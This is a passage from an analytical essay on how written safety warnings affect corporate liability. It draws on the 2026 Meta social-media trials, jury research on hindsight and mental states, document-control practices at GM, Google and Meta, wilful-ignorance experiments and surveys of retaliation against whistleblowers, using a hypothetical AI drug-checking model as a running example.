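In 2026, American juries heard two cases about harm to young users of Meta's platforms. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., claimed that the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube had caused her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Her complaints included "beauty" filters, some of which imitated the effects of plastic surgery.

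Meta had temporarily banned those filters, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lifted the ban. In a lawsuit described in Fortune (2023), state attorneys general alleged that he received memos in 2020 on what independent experts had told the company about the filters' effect on eating disorders and body image, especially in teenage girls, and that he cancelled a meeting on the subject and then vetoed a proposal to keep the filters off the platform. *Zuckerberg, Mosseri & Top Tech Execs Testify in Social Media Addiction Trials*, an account by the campaign group the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, says that all 18 experts whose views came up at the trial agreed that the filters could do this kind of harm. It also describes an email in which a senior employee, Margaret Stewart, urged Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and others to support a ban.

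The Los Angeles jurors saw a warning much like the ones Casper recommended. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes an email that, according to Kaley's lawyer, a Meta employee had sent to Zuckerberg. The employee, who had two teenage daughters, wrote about the pressure on girls of that age. She told him she respected and supported his decision, but wanted to say "for the record" that she did not think it was "the right call".

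Zuckerberg told the jury that Meta had allowed the filters without recommending them, and that denying them to users would have been "paternalistic". A few weeks later, jurors in New Mexico watched a recorded deposition in which he said he had not found the "anecdotal examples" convincing as clear evidence of harm (Fortune, 2026). These reasons address different parts of a recklessness charge. If free expression was worth the danger, the risk was justifiable, and if the evidence was weak, he had not consciously disregarded a substantial risk.

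The warnings were only part of the evidence. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that jurors also saw a document about bringing children in "as tweens" to "win big with teens". Another document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Meta's lawyers concentrated on causation. They cited records of abuse at home and pointed out that Kaley's therapist had never noted social media as a factor in her problems.

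In March 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that they had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, including $2.1 million against Meta. According to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026), jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages. A civil verdict in California requires at least nine of twelve votes.

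Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the email about the filters contributed to the verdict. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to set the verdict aside. She found substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of Instagram's young users, according to a passage quoted in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley. Meta and Google told MediaPost they would appeal (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*), and Meta had done so by July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

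In the New Mexico case, the state alleged that Meta had deceived the public by saying its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts. Jurors reviewed what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called "a raft" of internal correspondence and heard from former employees turned whistleblowers. Meta responded that it had always told parents that some harmful material gets through, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

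The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. A judge later ruled the platforms a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). In a deception case, a plaintiff can set an internal warning beside a public statement made at about the same time. The jury then has to decide only whether the company told people something it knew to be untrue or misleading, not whether the danger was great enough to require a different product.

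A coalition of states brought a similar case in federal court. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge refused to decide it in Meta's favour without a trial. She cited two 2019 emails that gave Zuckerberg research on "problematic use", meaning use that people feel unable to control. She also cited his deposition, in which he agreed that Meta knew this was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. One employee had written that "IG is a drug" and that Mosseri "freaked out" when the employee brought up dopamine.

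Meta argued that its public denials could not have been knowingly false, because the science of social media addiction was uncertain. No jury ruled on that argument. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, which ended the trial, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

### Does writing about a risk make jurors harsher?

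A real jury sees hundreds of exhibits at once, but an experiment can change one document and keep the rest of the case the same. Viscusi did something close to this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident. In some versions, the company had analysed the risk beforehand and decided that a safety improvement was not worth its cost. The kind of analysis also varied, including the monetary value the company assigned to saving a life.

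A sound analysis did not make jurors less likely to award punitive damages. Jurors ordered companies to pay more when the companies had followed the procedures of government agencies and put a higher value on life. Viscusi thought the higher value acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself.

Suppose a safety part would cost a carmaker $30 million and save four lives. The company would reject the part whether it valued a life at $1 million, for a total benefit of $4 million, or at $5 million, for a total of $20 million. A company that used the higher figure would be taking its customers' lives more seriously, but jurors who read that figure may start from it when they decide how much the company should pay.

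This is bad for an executive who receives a warning and handles it carefully. The law gives her a reason to compare the danger with the benefits and write down her conclusion, but Viscusi's jurors apparently gave no credit for such a comparison. The engineer also gains some extra leverage, because if his memo forces the executive to commission an analysis, she may have more to fear from a jury even if the analysis favours the launch. For the same reason, she may prefer never to receive the memo.

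Robert MacCoun, who studies legal decision-making, accepted Viscusi's results for the sake of argument but doubted his explanation. Viscusi had suggested that his jurors showed hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows it happened. MacCoun pointed out in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that a test for this bias has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. All of Viscusi's jurors knew about the accident, and he had no evidence that those who read a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. They may have thought it wrong to weigh lives against money. Ford's decision not to make an $11 change to each Pinto had caused an outcry for that reason.

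Because the accident was the same in every version, any difference in the awards must come from what the company had written. But a company's own cost-benefit analysis differs from an employee's objection because it shows both that the company knew of the danger and that it put a price on it. Jurors may have been punishing the company for setting that price rather than for what it knew. Blankenship's cruder remark about fines has the same flaw as evidence, since jurors may have reacted to his weighing of money against safety.

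### Jurors know how the story ended

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight directly in a 1995 experiment. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. They told another group that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% called the city negligent. An instruction from the judge to beware of hindsight made no difference.

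Hastie and Viscusi ran a similar study in 1998, about a railway that wanted to keep running trains over track that federal investigators had found dangerous. They asked some people to judge the decision without mentioning an accident, and told others that one had happened. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that jurors showed substantial hindsight bias and judges much less, and recommended that judges set punitive damages.

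Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that the study's design could not support these conclusions, partly because the participants had not deliberated and discussion might correct some errors. He also noted that Exxon had helped fund the research while facing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the work for that reason. MacCoun added that at least two other studies had found hindsight bias in professional judges, and that groups are somewhat less prone to it than individuals.

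Lempert also argued that hindsight can improve estimates of risk. After *Challenger* broke apart, people's estimates of the danger of launching in cold weather were probably much more accurate than before. Hindsight is therefore useful in deciding whether to launch the next shuttle, but less useful in a trial for recklessness, where the jury has to decide what the executive believed at the time. Lempert thought hindsight bias was a bigger problem when punitive damages were meant to punish immoral conduct than when they were meant to manage risk.

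Hindsight probably makes an old warning look more convincing than it did when it arrived. If an executive thought the engineer had a one in fifty chance of being right, jurors who know that patients died may find that hard to believe. But a written warning also records what people thought before the harm, which could help the executive. If the engineer wrote that the chance of a fatal error was 2%, her lawyer can point jurors to that figure. If he just told her in conversation that he was "worried", jurors have only the deaths to judge by.

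### Telling one state of mind from another

Jurors may not apply the legal categories as lawyers intend, even when they know what an executive believed. *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?* (Mueller, Solan and Darley, 2012) reports a series of experiments about an employer whose conduct injured an employee. The researchers varied the employer's state of mind and what he knew about the danger, then asked people what liability he should face.

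People's answers roughly matched the legal categories when the researchers asked directly about the employer's state of mind, but moral judgment played a larger part when they asked about consequences. Many people held an employer who had knowingly put someone at risk as responsible as one who had meant to cause the injury, even if the known risk was low. When asked, the same people did not describe the employer's conduct as intentional.

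This finding is encouraging for an engineer reporting a 2% risk. Lawyers can argue about whether 2% is "substantial", but ordinary people may care more that the executive knew of the risk at all. However, the finding comes from individuals answering a survey, and a real jury would hear instructions on the law and argue about them.

What the employer knew about the injury also mattered. People judged him just as harshly if he knew that someone would be hurt but not who, although criminal law has generally been more lenient towards statistical deaths. They were less likely to call the harm intentional if he knew it would happen but not when. If he did not know how it would happen, few called it intentional, and people imposed significantly smaller consequences. An engineer who writes that a model "will eventually hurt somebody" therefore gives jurors much less reason to blame the executive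 than one who writes that it approves fatal opioid doses for patients with kidney failure.

Francis Shen and colleagues found in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011) that participants could distinguish purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct reasonably well, but often confused knowing conduct with reckless conduct. This confusion would matter more if an AI executive were charged with murder for knowingly causing deaths than if the charge were reckless homicide, which requires the jury to separate recklessness from negligence.

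### Which warnings convict

| Defendant | What reached the top | Other evidence of state of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blankenship | Daily citation reports and a safety official's warnings | His instructions to put coal first | Guilty of a misdemeanour, not guilty of felonies |
| Holmes | Emails from the laboratory director | False statements to investors | Guilty of defrauding investors, not patients |
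| Tokyo Electric executives | An internal estimate based on a government assessment | A request for further study | Not guilty; civil award reversed |
| Meta (Los Angeles) | Memos, research and an employee's objection | Documents about attracting children | Negligent and malicious; under appeal |

In every case, the warning showed that the defendant had been told, but it was much weaker evidence that the defendant had believed it. Prosecutors and plaintiffs who won usually also had evidence of what the defendants thought, from something the defendants had said, written or done. Muto's response to the tsunami estimate, by contrast, suggested he was trying to find out whether it was right. This is another reason for an engineer to ask the executive for a reply, which may be better evidence than the engineer's own memo.

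It also helps if someone with authority has already confirmed the danger. Blankenship could hardly dismiss hundreds of federal citations as one employee's opinion, whereas experts disagreed about the earthquake assessment. The cost of acting on the warning probably matters too. Keeping a ban on some filters would have cost Meta very little, and the law required Massey to ventilate its mine, but Tokyo Electric might have had to shut a nuclear plant. A request to postpone an AI launch for two weeks looks closer to keeping the filter ban than to shutting the plant, but a request to stop developing a whole class of models does not.

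None of these courts convicted an executive of causing a death. Blankenship's offence was breaking safety rules and Holmes's was deceiving investors, while the Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts were against companies. A prosecutor who relied on a memo to charge an AI executive with reckless homicide would be asking a jury for more than any of these cases produced.

These cases are also a selected sample, which distorts the picture in more than one direction. Prosecutors choose the cases they expect to win. Suppose a hundred disasters follow written warnings, and prosecutors bring charges in the ten with the best evidence and win eight. Anyone who looks only at the trials will see a conviction rate of 80%, but the rate across all the disasters is 8%, which is the figure that should matter to an executive deciding whether to override a memo.

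In civil cases, a company with damaging documents has a strong reason to settle before a jury sees them. After the Los Angeles verdict, the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Two more teenagers settled with Meta in October 2026, one after jury selection had begun. The pending suits against OpenAI could also end with a large payment and no finding about what anyone knew.

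Courts also rarely see warnings that turned out to be wrong or that persuaded an executive to wait. If an engineer's memo about the opioid doses had delayed the launch until his team fixed the model, the patients would have lived and nobody would have sued. A study of trials would not include that memo, although it is the kind Casper hoped staff would write.

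## Do companies keep warnings out of the record?

If written warnings make executives easier to punish, companies have a reason to control what their staff write down. Few would admit to doing so, but lawsuits have revealed training slides, chat settings and lawyers' advice from several large companies, some of which put considerable effort into it.

### Five ways to lose a warning

Suppose the engineer at the AI company has found, or is about to find, fatal doses in 3 of 200 test orders. The company can limit the evidence he creates in at least five ways.

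| Method | What happens to his warning | How a plaintiff might still prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff to avoid certain words | He writes that the model "did not perform as designed" | The test results, or the training slides |
| Moving talk to calls or disappearing messages | He says on a call that patients will die, and nobody takes notes | His testimony |
| Short retention periods | The company's system deletes his email after 60 days | Copies elsewhere |
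| Copying in lawyers | The company marks his email privileged and withholds it | A judge can read it in private and reject the claim |
| Not commissioning studies | He never runs the test | There is nothing to find |

A 2008 General Motors presentation is an unusually frank example of word training. It listed dozens of words that engineers should avoid when writing about problems with vehicles, and US regulators released it in 2014, after faulty ignition switches in GM cars had killed people. Some of the words were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "Kevorkianesque", but the list also included "dangerous", "defect" and "safety". "Catastrophic" and "Challenger" were on it too, so an engineer who followed it would have had trouble writing anything like Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings. GM also gave engineers the sensible advice to stick to facts, but a statement that a part is dangerous can be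 factual.

Staff may also stop writing things down even when no written rule requires it. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate the switches, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to.

Copying in a lawyer does not make an ordinary safety warning privileged, but it can keep the warning from a plaintiff for a long time. The plaintiff has to challenge the privilege claim without reading the email, and a large company may withhold thousands of emails at once. A federal judge in California ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents after plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers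 use when logging withheld documents.

### Google's missing chats

Three federal judges have criticised Google's record-keeping in separate antitrust cases. In a training course called Communicate with Care, Google taught employees that their messages could end up in court. The Justice Department alleged that Google also taught them in the course to protect emails on sensitive business deals by adding a lawyer, a privilege label and a request for advice. In another presentation, Google told its search team to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance".

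Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case about Google's search engine, found that employees had followed the advice about lawyers closely. Google's lawyers withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then reviewed them again and handed them over. *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitting that he too had marked emails privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential".

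Google also lost many of its internal chats because its system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. Google kept this setting after the games company Epic sued it in August 2020, and left employees to decide which chats to save. In 2023 Judge James Donato called this a "don't ask, don't tell" policy and ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the dispute over the chats. Google replied that it had worked conscientiously for years and had produced more than three million documents, including thousands of chats, according to BNN Bloomberg.

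At the Epic trial later that year, Donato told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic. Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail", but he imposed no penalty because it would not have changed his conclusion that Google had broken the law. Judge Leonie Brinkema also imposed no penalty in a 2025 case about online advertising. She wrote that Google's disregard for the rules on preserving evidence "may well be sanctionable", but she had already found enough evidence against the company without penalizing it for the missing chats.

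Google lost all three cases despite controlling its records, but the plaintiffs could prove much of what they needed from contracts, prices and market data, which Google could not delete. A prosecutor trying to show that an AI executive knew about fatal doses would have less other evidence to rely on if a message were missing.

### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The allegations against Meta are closer to the engineer's situation, because they concern research on harm to users. The main dispute was over four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers.

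Judge Yvonne Williams summarised the four documents in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove the parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on the harmful content teenagers saw. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work, among other things.

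The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of lawsuits in California over harm to young users. Meta had given the documents to the District's lawyers, then taken them back, saying they were privileged.

Privilege ordinarily covers advice on how to reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit, even when the client has done something wrong. The crime-fraud exception removes that protection if the client used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, the other side must show probable cause of this, a much lower standard than proof at trial. The exception there also covers some other misconduct that undermines the court process. Williams found probable cause that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, and ordered the company to produce the documents within a week. She noted in a footnote that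 she had not decided whether Meta had actually done so.

Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). Williams refused to reconsider, saying the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

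Two California courts reviewed the same documents and ruled for Meta. The federal court, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, agreed that advice to destroy evidence could lose its privilege, but found that nothing had disappeared. In the first two documents, researchers had talked about changing a study proposal, and one of them said that "ultimately" the wording stayed the same. The discussion in the third was about redesigning the study, not altering evidence. Meta's lawyers had suggested several edits to the slides in the fourth, but the company still had the earlier versions. The court ordered Meta to give the plaintiffs the earlier versions of all the material so that they could see what had changed, and said they could raise the issue again if those versions did not exist.

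The District's Court of Appeals let Williams's orders stand in July 2026. It said it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used the advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The ruling is therefore not a finding that Meta did so.

Under the California approach, a lawyer can advise a company in confidence not to study a danger. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities", as long as nobody destroys evidence of the research or conceals it in the lawsuit. If a lawyer told the AI company not to test its model on patients with kidney failure, the families could tell a jury that the company never ran the test, but they could not use the lawyer's advice to explain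 why.

### The slide that Instagram's head did not see

A trial in Oakland in August 2026 revealed more about the presentation in the fourth document. Instagram's designers had prepared it in July 2023 for the company's leaders, including its head, Adam Mosseri. According to one slide, the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was 2.5 times as large among teenagers as among adults. Another figure showed that teenagers saw content Instagram considered unsuitable for them at 1.5 times the adult rate.

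Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* describes messages in which a company lawyer told staff to remove these figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that the messages also mentioned his "litigation exposure". Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that he was surprised because nobody had told him to "hide data from leadership" before.

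Yet the information still reached leaders. Fogu said that he was allowed to give them the figures aloud, and that reports linked in the presentation contained them. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that he said, under questioning by Meta's lawyer, that the 1.5 figure appeared on a different slide. He also called the presentation the "catalyst" for Instagram's teen accounts, introduced in 2024.

If the lawyer wanted Instagram's leaders to know the figures without leaving proof on the slide, the lawyer was trying to keep the information effect and remove the evidence effect. That would be less dangerous for the public than keeping the leaders ignorant, because they could still act on the figures. But an employee would lose leverage over a leader who heard the figures and was not persuaded.

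Mosseri testified that he had not known about the advice and had never encouraged his team to bring him less information. He thought it made sense for lawyers to check that a presentation was accurate. If he is right that he didn't know, the episode also shows a weakness in the doctrine of wilful blindness. The doctrine requires a deliberate act by the person who stays ignorant, but a lawyer can keep a warning from an executive without the executive asking. Meta settled the case the day after he began testifying, so the jury never said what it made of the messages.

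### Research that nobody did

Meta has also been accused of preventing or destroying research. Two former researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about children using the company's virtual reality headsets. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) accuses Meta of "manipulation of research to cover up dangers". Sattizahn had interviewed a teenage boy in Germany who said that strangers had propositioned him and his younger sibling through the headsets. According to PBS, Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the specific allegations. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that the other researcher, Cayce Savage, said the company had told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were suffering.

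Meta said these accounts relied on a few examples chosen to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Approving that many studies makes it hard to believe that Meta avoided research altogether, but it does not resolve Savage's complaint about which questions the company would let her ask. Meta's lawyers did not cross-examine either witness. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that newly unredacted court filings contain a related claim, that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health.

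### What careful companies have to fear

Companies also have legitimate reasons to worry about what their employees write. Suppose an engineer emails a friend at work that "this thing is going to kill someone and we're being negligent", but he is guessing because he has not tested the drug-checking model. If a patient later dies for an unrelated reason, the family's lawyers will still want to question him, his friend and everyone they might have told. The company may win after paying its lawyers for months, or it may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense.

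*Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta in the District of Columbia, argues that lawyers routinely point out wording that makes one employee's speculation look like the company's conclusion, and tell staff who are not lawyers to avoid phrases such as "this is negligence". If a court treated all such advice as an attempt to obscure liability, the Chamber argues, companies would be less candid with their lawyers because they could no longer be sure that those conversations would stay confidential.

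Much of this advice would improve a warning. An engineer who learned to cut "we're being negligent" and keep "it approved a fatal dose in 3 of 200 test orders" would write stronger evidence, because only the second statement shows the chief executive what is wrong with the model. The advice to remove figures from the Instagram slide is harder to defend this way, unless the lawyer had reason to think the figures were wrong.

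The Chamber's brief also says lawyers commonly warn against creating documents that do not reflect the company's "final position on a matter". An engineer who followed this advice would not write down his objection to a launch his company had approved.

### When deletion backfires

A company can lawfully delete documents on a routine schedule until it expects a lawsuit, even if it chose the schedule partly to limit what others could find. The Supreme Court called such policies "common in business" in 2005, when it overturned the conviction of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shredded documents about its client Enron. The Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

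An AI developer's duty to keep messages may begin too late to preserve a warning. If the engineer emails his warning in January, the email system deletes it in March and the first patient dies in June, the families may have no remedy for the deleted email. They could argue that an email predicting deaths should itself have made the company expect a lawsuit, but a judge might not agree.

Once the duty applies, the penalty in a federal civil case depends mainly on the company's intent. If the company was only careless and the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order enough to repair the damage, such as letting the plaintiffs tell jurors about the missing messages. If the company meant to hide the messages, the judge can tell jurors to presume they were unfavorable to the company, which is called an adverse inference, or even decide the case against it. Messages that survive elsewhere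 do not count as lost. The federal court in California reasoned similarly about Meta's earlier drafts.

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of losing a lawsuit with the engineer's email on file and a 5% chance without it. If the judge discovers that the company deleted the email to hide it, the penalty raises the chance of losing to 70%. Deleting the email then helps the company unless the chance of discovery is above about 54%. If the penalty only brought the chance of losing back to 40%, the company would never do worse in the lawsuit by deleting the email, even if it was certain to get caught. To deter deletion, courts therefore have to do more than restore the odds the company would have faced with the email on file.

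None of these penalties applies if the engineer never wrote the email or never ran the test. As courts get better at detecting deletion, a company that wants to avoid a record has more reason to keep its engineers from writing such emails or running such tests.

### Students who chose not to know

Laboratory experiments can show whether people avoid information that would make it harder to act selfishly. This is only indirect evidence about executives, but trial records cannot show what executives would have done without the threat of a lawsuit.

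In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked students to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. The first gave the student $6 and the stranger $1, while the second gave them $5 each. When students knew this, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, students still knew their own payments but not the stranger's. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 option was better for both people. Students could find out which for free by clicking a button.

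In that version, 44% of students chose not to find out. When the amounts were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split. Many of them were apparently willing to take an extra dollar at a stranger's expense as long as they did not have to know it. The experiment was small, with 32 students making the choice in the second version.

Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of studies with 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided information about how their choice affected someone else. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could stay ignorant than when they received the information automatically. Those who chose to find out were also more generous than those who received the information automatically. This suggests some avoiders wanted an excuse,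 while others may just not have bothered to click.

These games leave out most of what an executive has to consider. The students faced no court, played for a few dollars and would never meet the stranger. An executive may own shares that would collapse after a disaster, and may hear unwelcome news from her lawyers, board or colleagues. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) made the game a little more like a courtroom by letting a third person punish the divider. Dividers who had stayed ignorant were punished less for an unfair result than those who had caused it knowingly, so ignorance can protect people even when the person judging them knows they chose it.

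The experiments also suggest a way to make it harder for executives to stay ignorant. Zachary Grossman (2014) found that far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to choose ignorance than when it was the default. If an AI company automatically sent its chief executive the results of every failed safety test, she would have to ask someone to stop sending them to stay ignorant, and a prosecutor could use that request as evidence.

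### Is knowledge-based liability the cause?

Fear of lawsuits clearly influenced some of these practices. In a 2008 memo, Google told staff that it faced several significant legal and regulatory matters, asked them to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects, and said instant messages would be off the record by default. Meta's researchers mentioned litigation risk in their messages. But a company can fear lawsuits even when its liability doesn't depend on what its executives knew.

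The antitrust plaintiffs suing Google wanted its internal messages because candid messages can show what a business practice was for and make the company's explanations less believable in court. This gave Google a reason to limit its written record, even though the plaintiffs did not have to prove that any executive knew of a danger and consciously disregarded it. Legislators who replaced recklessness with strict liability for AI disasters should therefore not expect developers to start writing freely.

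Meta's first two documents come closest to supporting the theory. As Williams read them, the lawyers wanted to remove passages because they showed what the company knew. Someone worried about punitive damages or a claim of deliberate deception would do that. But the lawyers also had other reasons to dislike the research, because the District's consumer protection law can make a company liable for a misleading statement even if it did not mean to mislead, and the lawsuits in California included negligence claims.

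Companies also worry about leaks. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, gave journalists internal research on the harm Instagram did to teenagers, in what became known as the Facebook Files. Mosseri testified that Instagram then moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and gave fewer people access to it. A Meta analyst told a jury in Tennessee that the leak had shown him how outsiders would misrepresent such research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that the messages about the 2023 presentation referred both to "litigation risk" and to avoiding "more facebook files".

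The known cases are also a poor guide to how common the practices are. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most embarrassing messages, which makes companies look worse than they usually are. But a company that keeps warnings off paper leaves little evidence, and the practices at GM, Google and Meta are known partly because those companies wrote their instructions down.

A better test would compare similar companies before and after a change in the mental state that the law requires for liability. Illinois would make such a change if it passed Senate Bill 3444, under which developers that published the required documents would be liable for the largest disasters only if they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Researchers could check whether those developers began deleting records sooner, testing less or sending fewer test results to their executives, if the developers let them see the records.

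## What happens to people who put warnings in writing

An engineer who considers emailing a warning to the chief executive also has to think about his job. If executives gain by excluding people who write warnings, those people should lose access, influence or employment more often than colleagues who keep quiet. Many say this has happened to them. It is harder to establish how often they are right, and harder still to show that an executive's fear of liability was the reason.

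### What workplace surveys can measure

*The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) is one of the largest surveys on the subject. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit that companies help to fund, used an online panel to survey 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 72% of those who had seen misconduct reported it, and 46% of those who reported it thought they had suffered retaliation. The retaliation figure ranged from 30% in Brazil to 74% in India. In the United States, 62% of those who saw misconduct reported it, and 53% of those who reported it thought they had suffered retaliation, which is about 33 of every 100 employees who saw misconduct.

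According to ECI, the most common form of perceived retaliation is exclusion, and most retaliation happens within three weeks of the report. An executive who wanted to keep an engineer from learning more bad news would exclude him, but so would a manager who was just annoyed.

The American figures for retaliation have varied too much to be reliable. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the rate at 44%, up from 22% in 2013. For 2020, ECI's 2023 report gives 71%, while EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a tribal government's staff newsletter, gives 79%, citing an earlier ECI report. In 2022 the rate was 53%. Changes in managers' behavior probably do not explain swings this large. ECI's *GBES 2023* (2023) acknowledges that its questions about retaliation changed in the last two surveys, so global trends from before 2020 are unavailable.

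Other surveys produce lower numbers. In a 2024 survey of 16 countries by the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, 29% of those in the British sample of 753 who had raised concerns reported personal disadvantage or retaliation, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees said they had faced or witnessed adverse consequences after someone reported misconduct, compared with four in ten board members.

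These surveys record what people believe happened to them, and none compares people who reported misconduct with similar colleagues who didn't. Suppose 30 of every 100 employees miss a promotion or are left out of something important in any given year. If 100 people report misconduct, about 30 will have a setback like this anyway, and many will suspect that the report caused it. A rate of 46% could then mean that reporting harmed 16 of the 100. The surveys can also miss retaliation, because an engineer may never learn that a manager kept him off a team.

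The results are worse for people whose cases become public. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the named employees who exposed the frauds, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities significantly altered. These people had accused their employers of fraud, which is much more hostile than asking to delay a launch.

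### Formal objections at a nuclear regulator

None of those surveys isolates people who put a technical disagreement in writing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear plants, has tried to study these people among its own staff. NRC employees can put their dissent on the record by filing a non-concurrence to object to a document that managers are still approving, or a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already taken.

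The agency's Office of Enforcement sent anonymous surveys to staff who had used either process, first for cases closed by the end of 2013 and then for cases closed between 2014 and 2016. Its study circulated inside the agency in January 2018, and NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) made most of it public that June. Many respondents believed they had suffered for objecting, and reported lower performance ratings, exclusion from work, reassignment and missed chances for career development.

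The NRC blacked out the percentages. When a critic appealed, it replied that so few people had filed objections, many of them publicly known, that the answers could reveal who had said what. The NRC (2014) had counted only 28 differing professional opinions since 2004.

*Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) gives some results from a 2013 survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Of those surveyed, 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, 25% thought they had missed promotions, and 25% said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views. The first four percentages match six, five, two and two people out of eight, but 32% is not possible with eight people. Either more people answered, or some of the percentages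 describe only a subgroup, such as those who had reported some harm.

The critic, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained an uncensored page from a confidential source. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he worked out that about nine people who had filed differing professional opinions answered the first survey. Every respondent to the second survey reported a negative consequence, but he acknowledged that there might have been only one.

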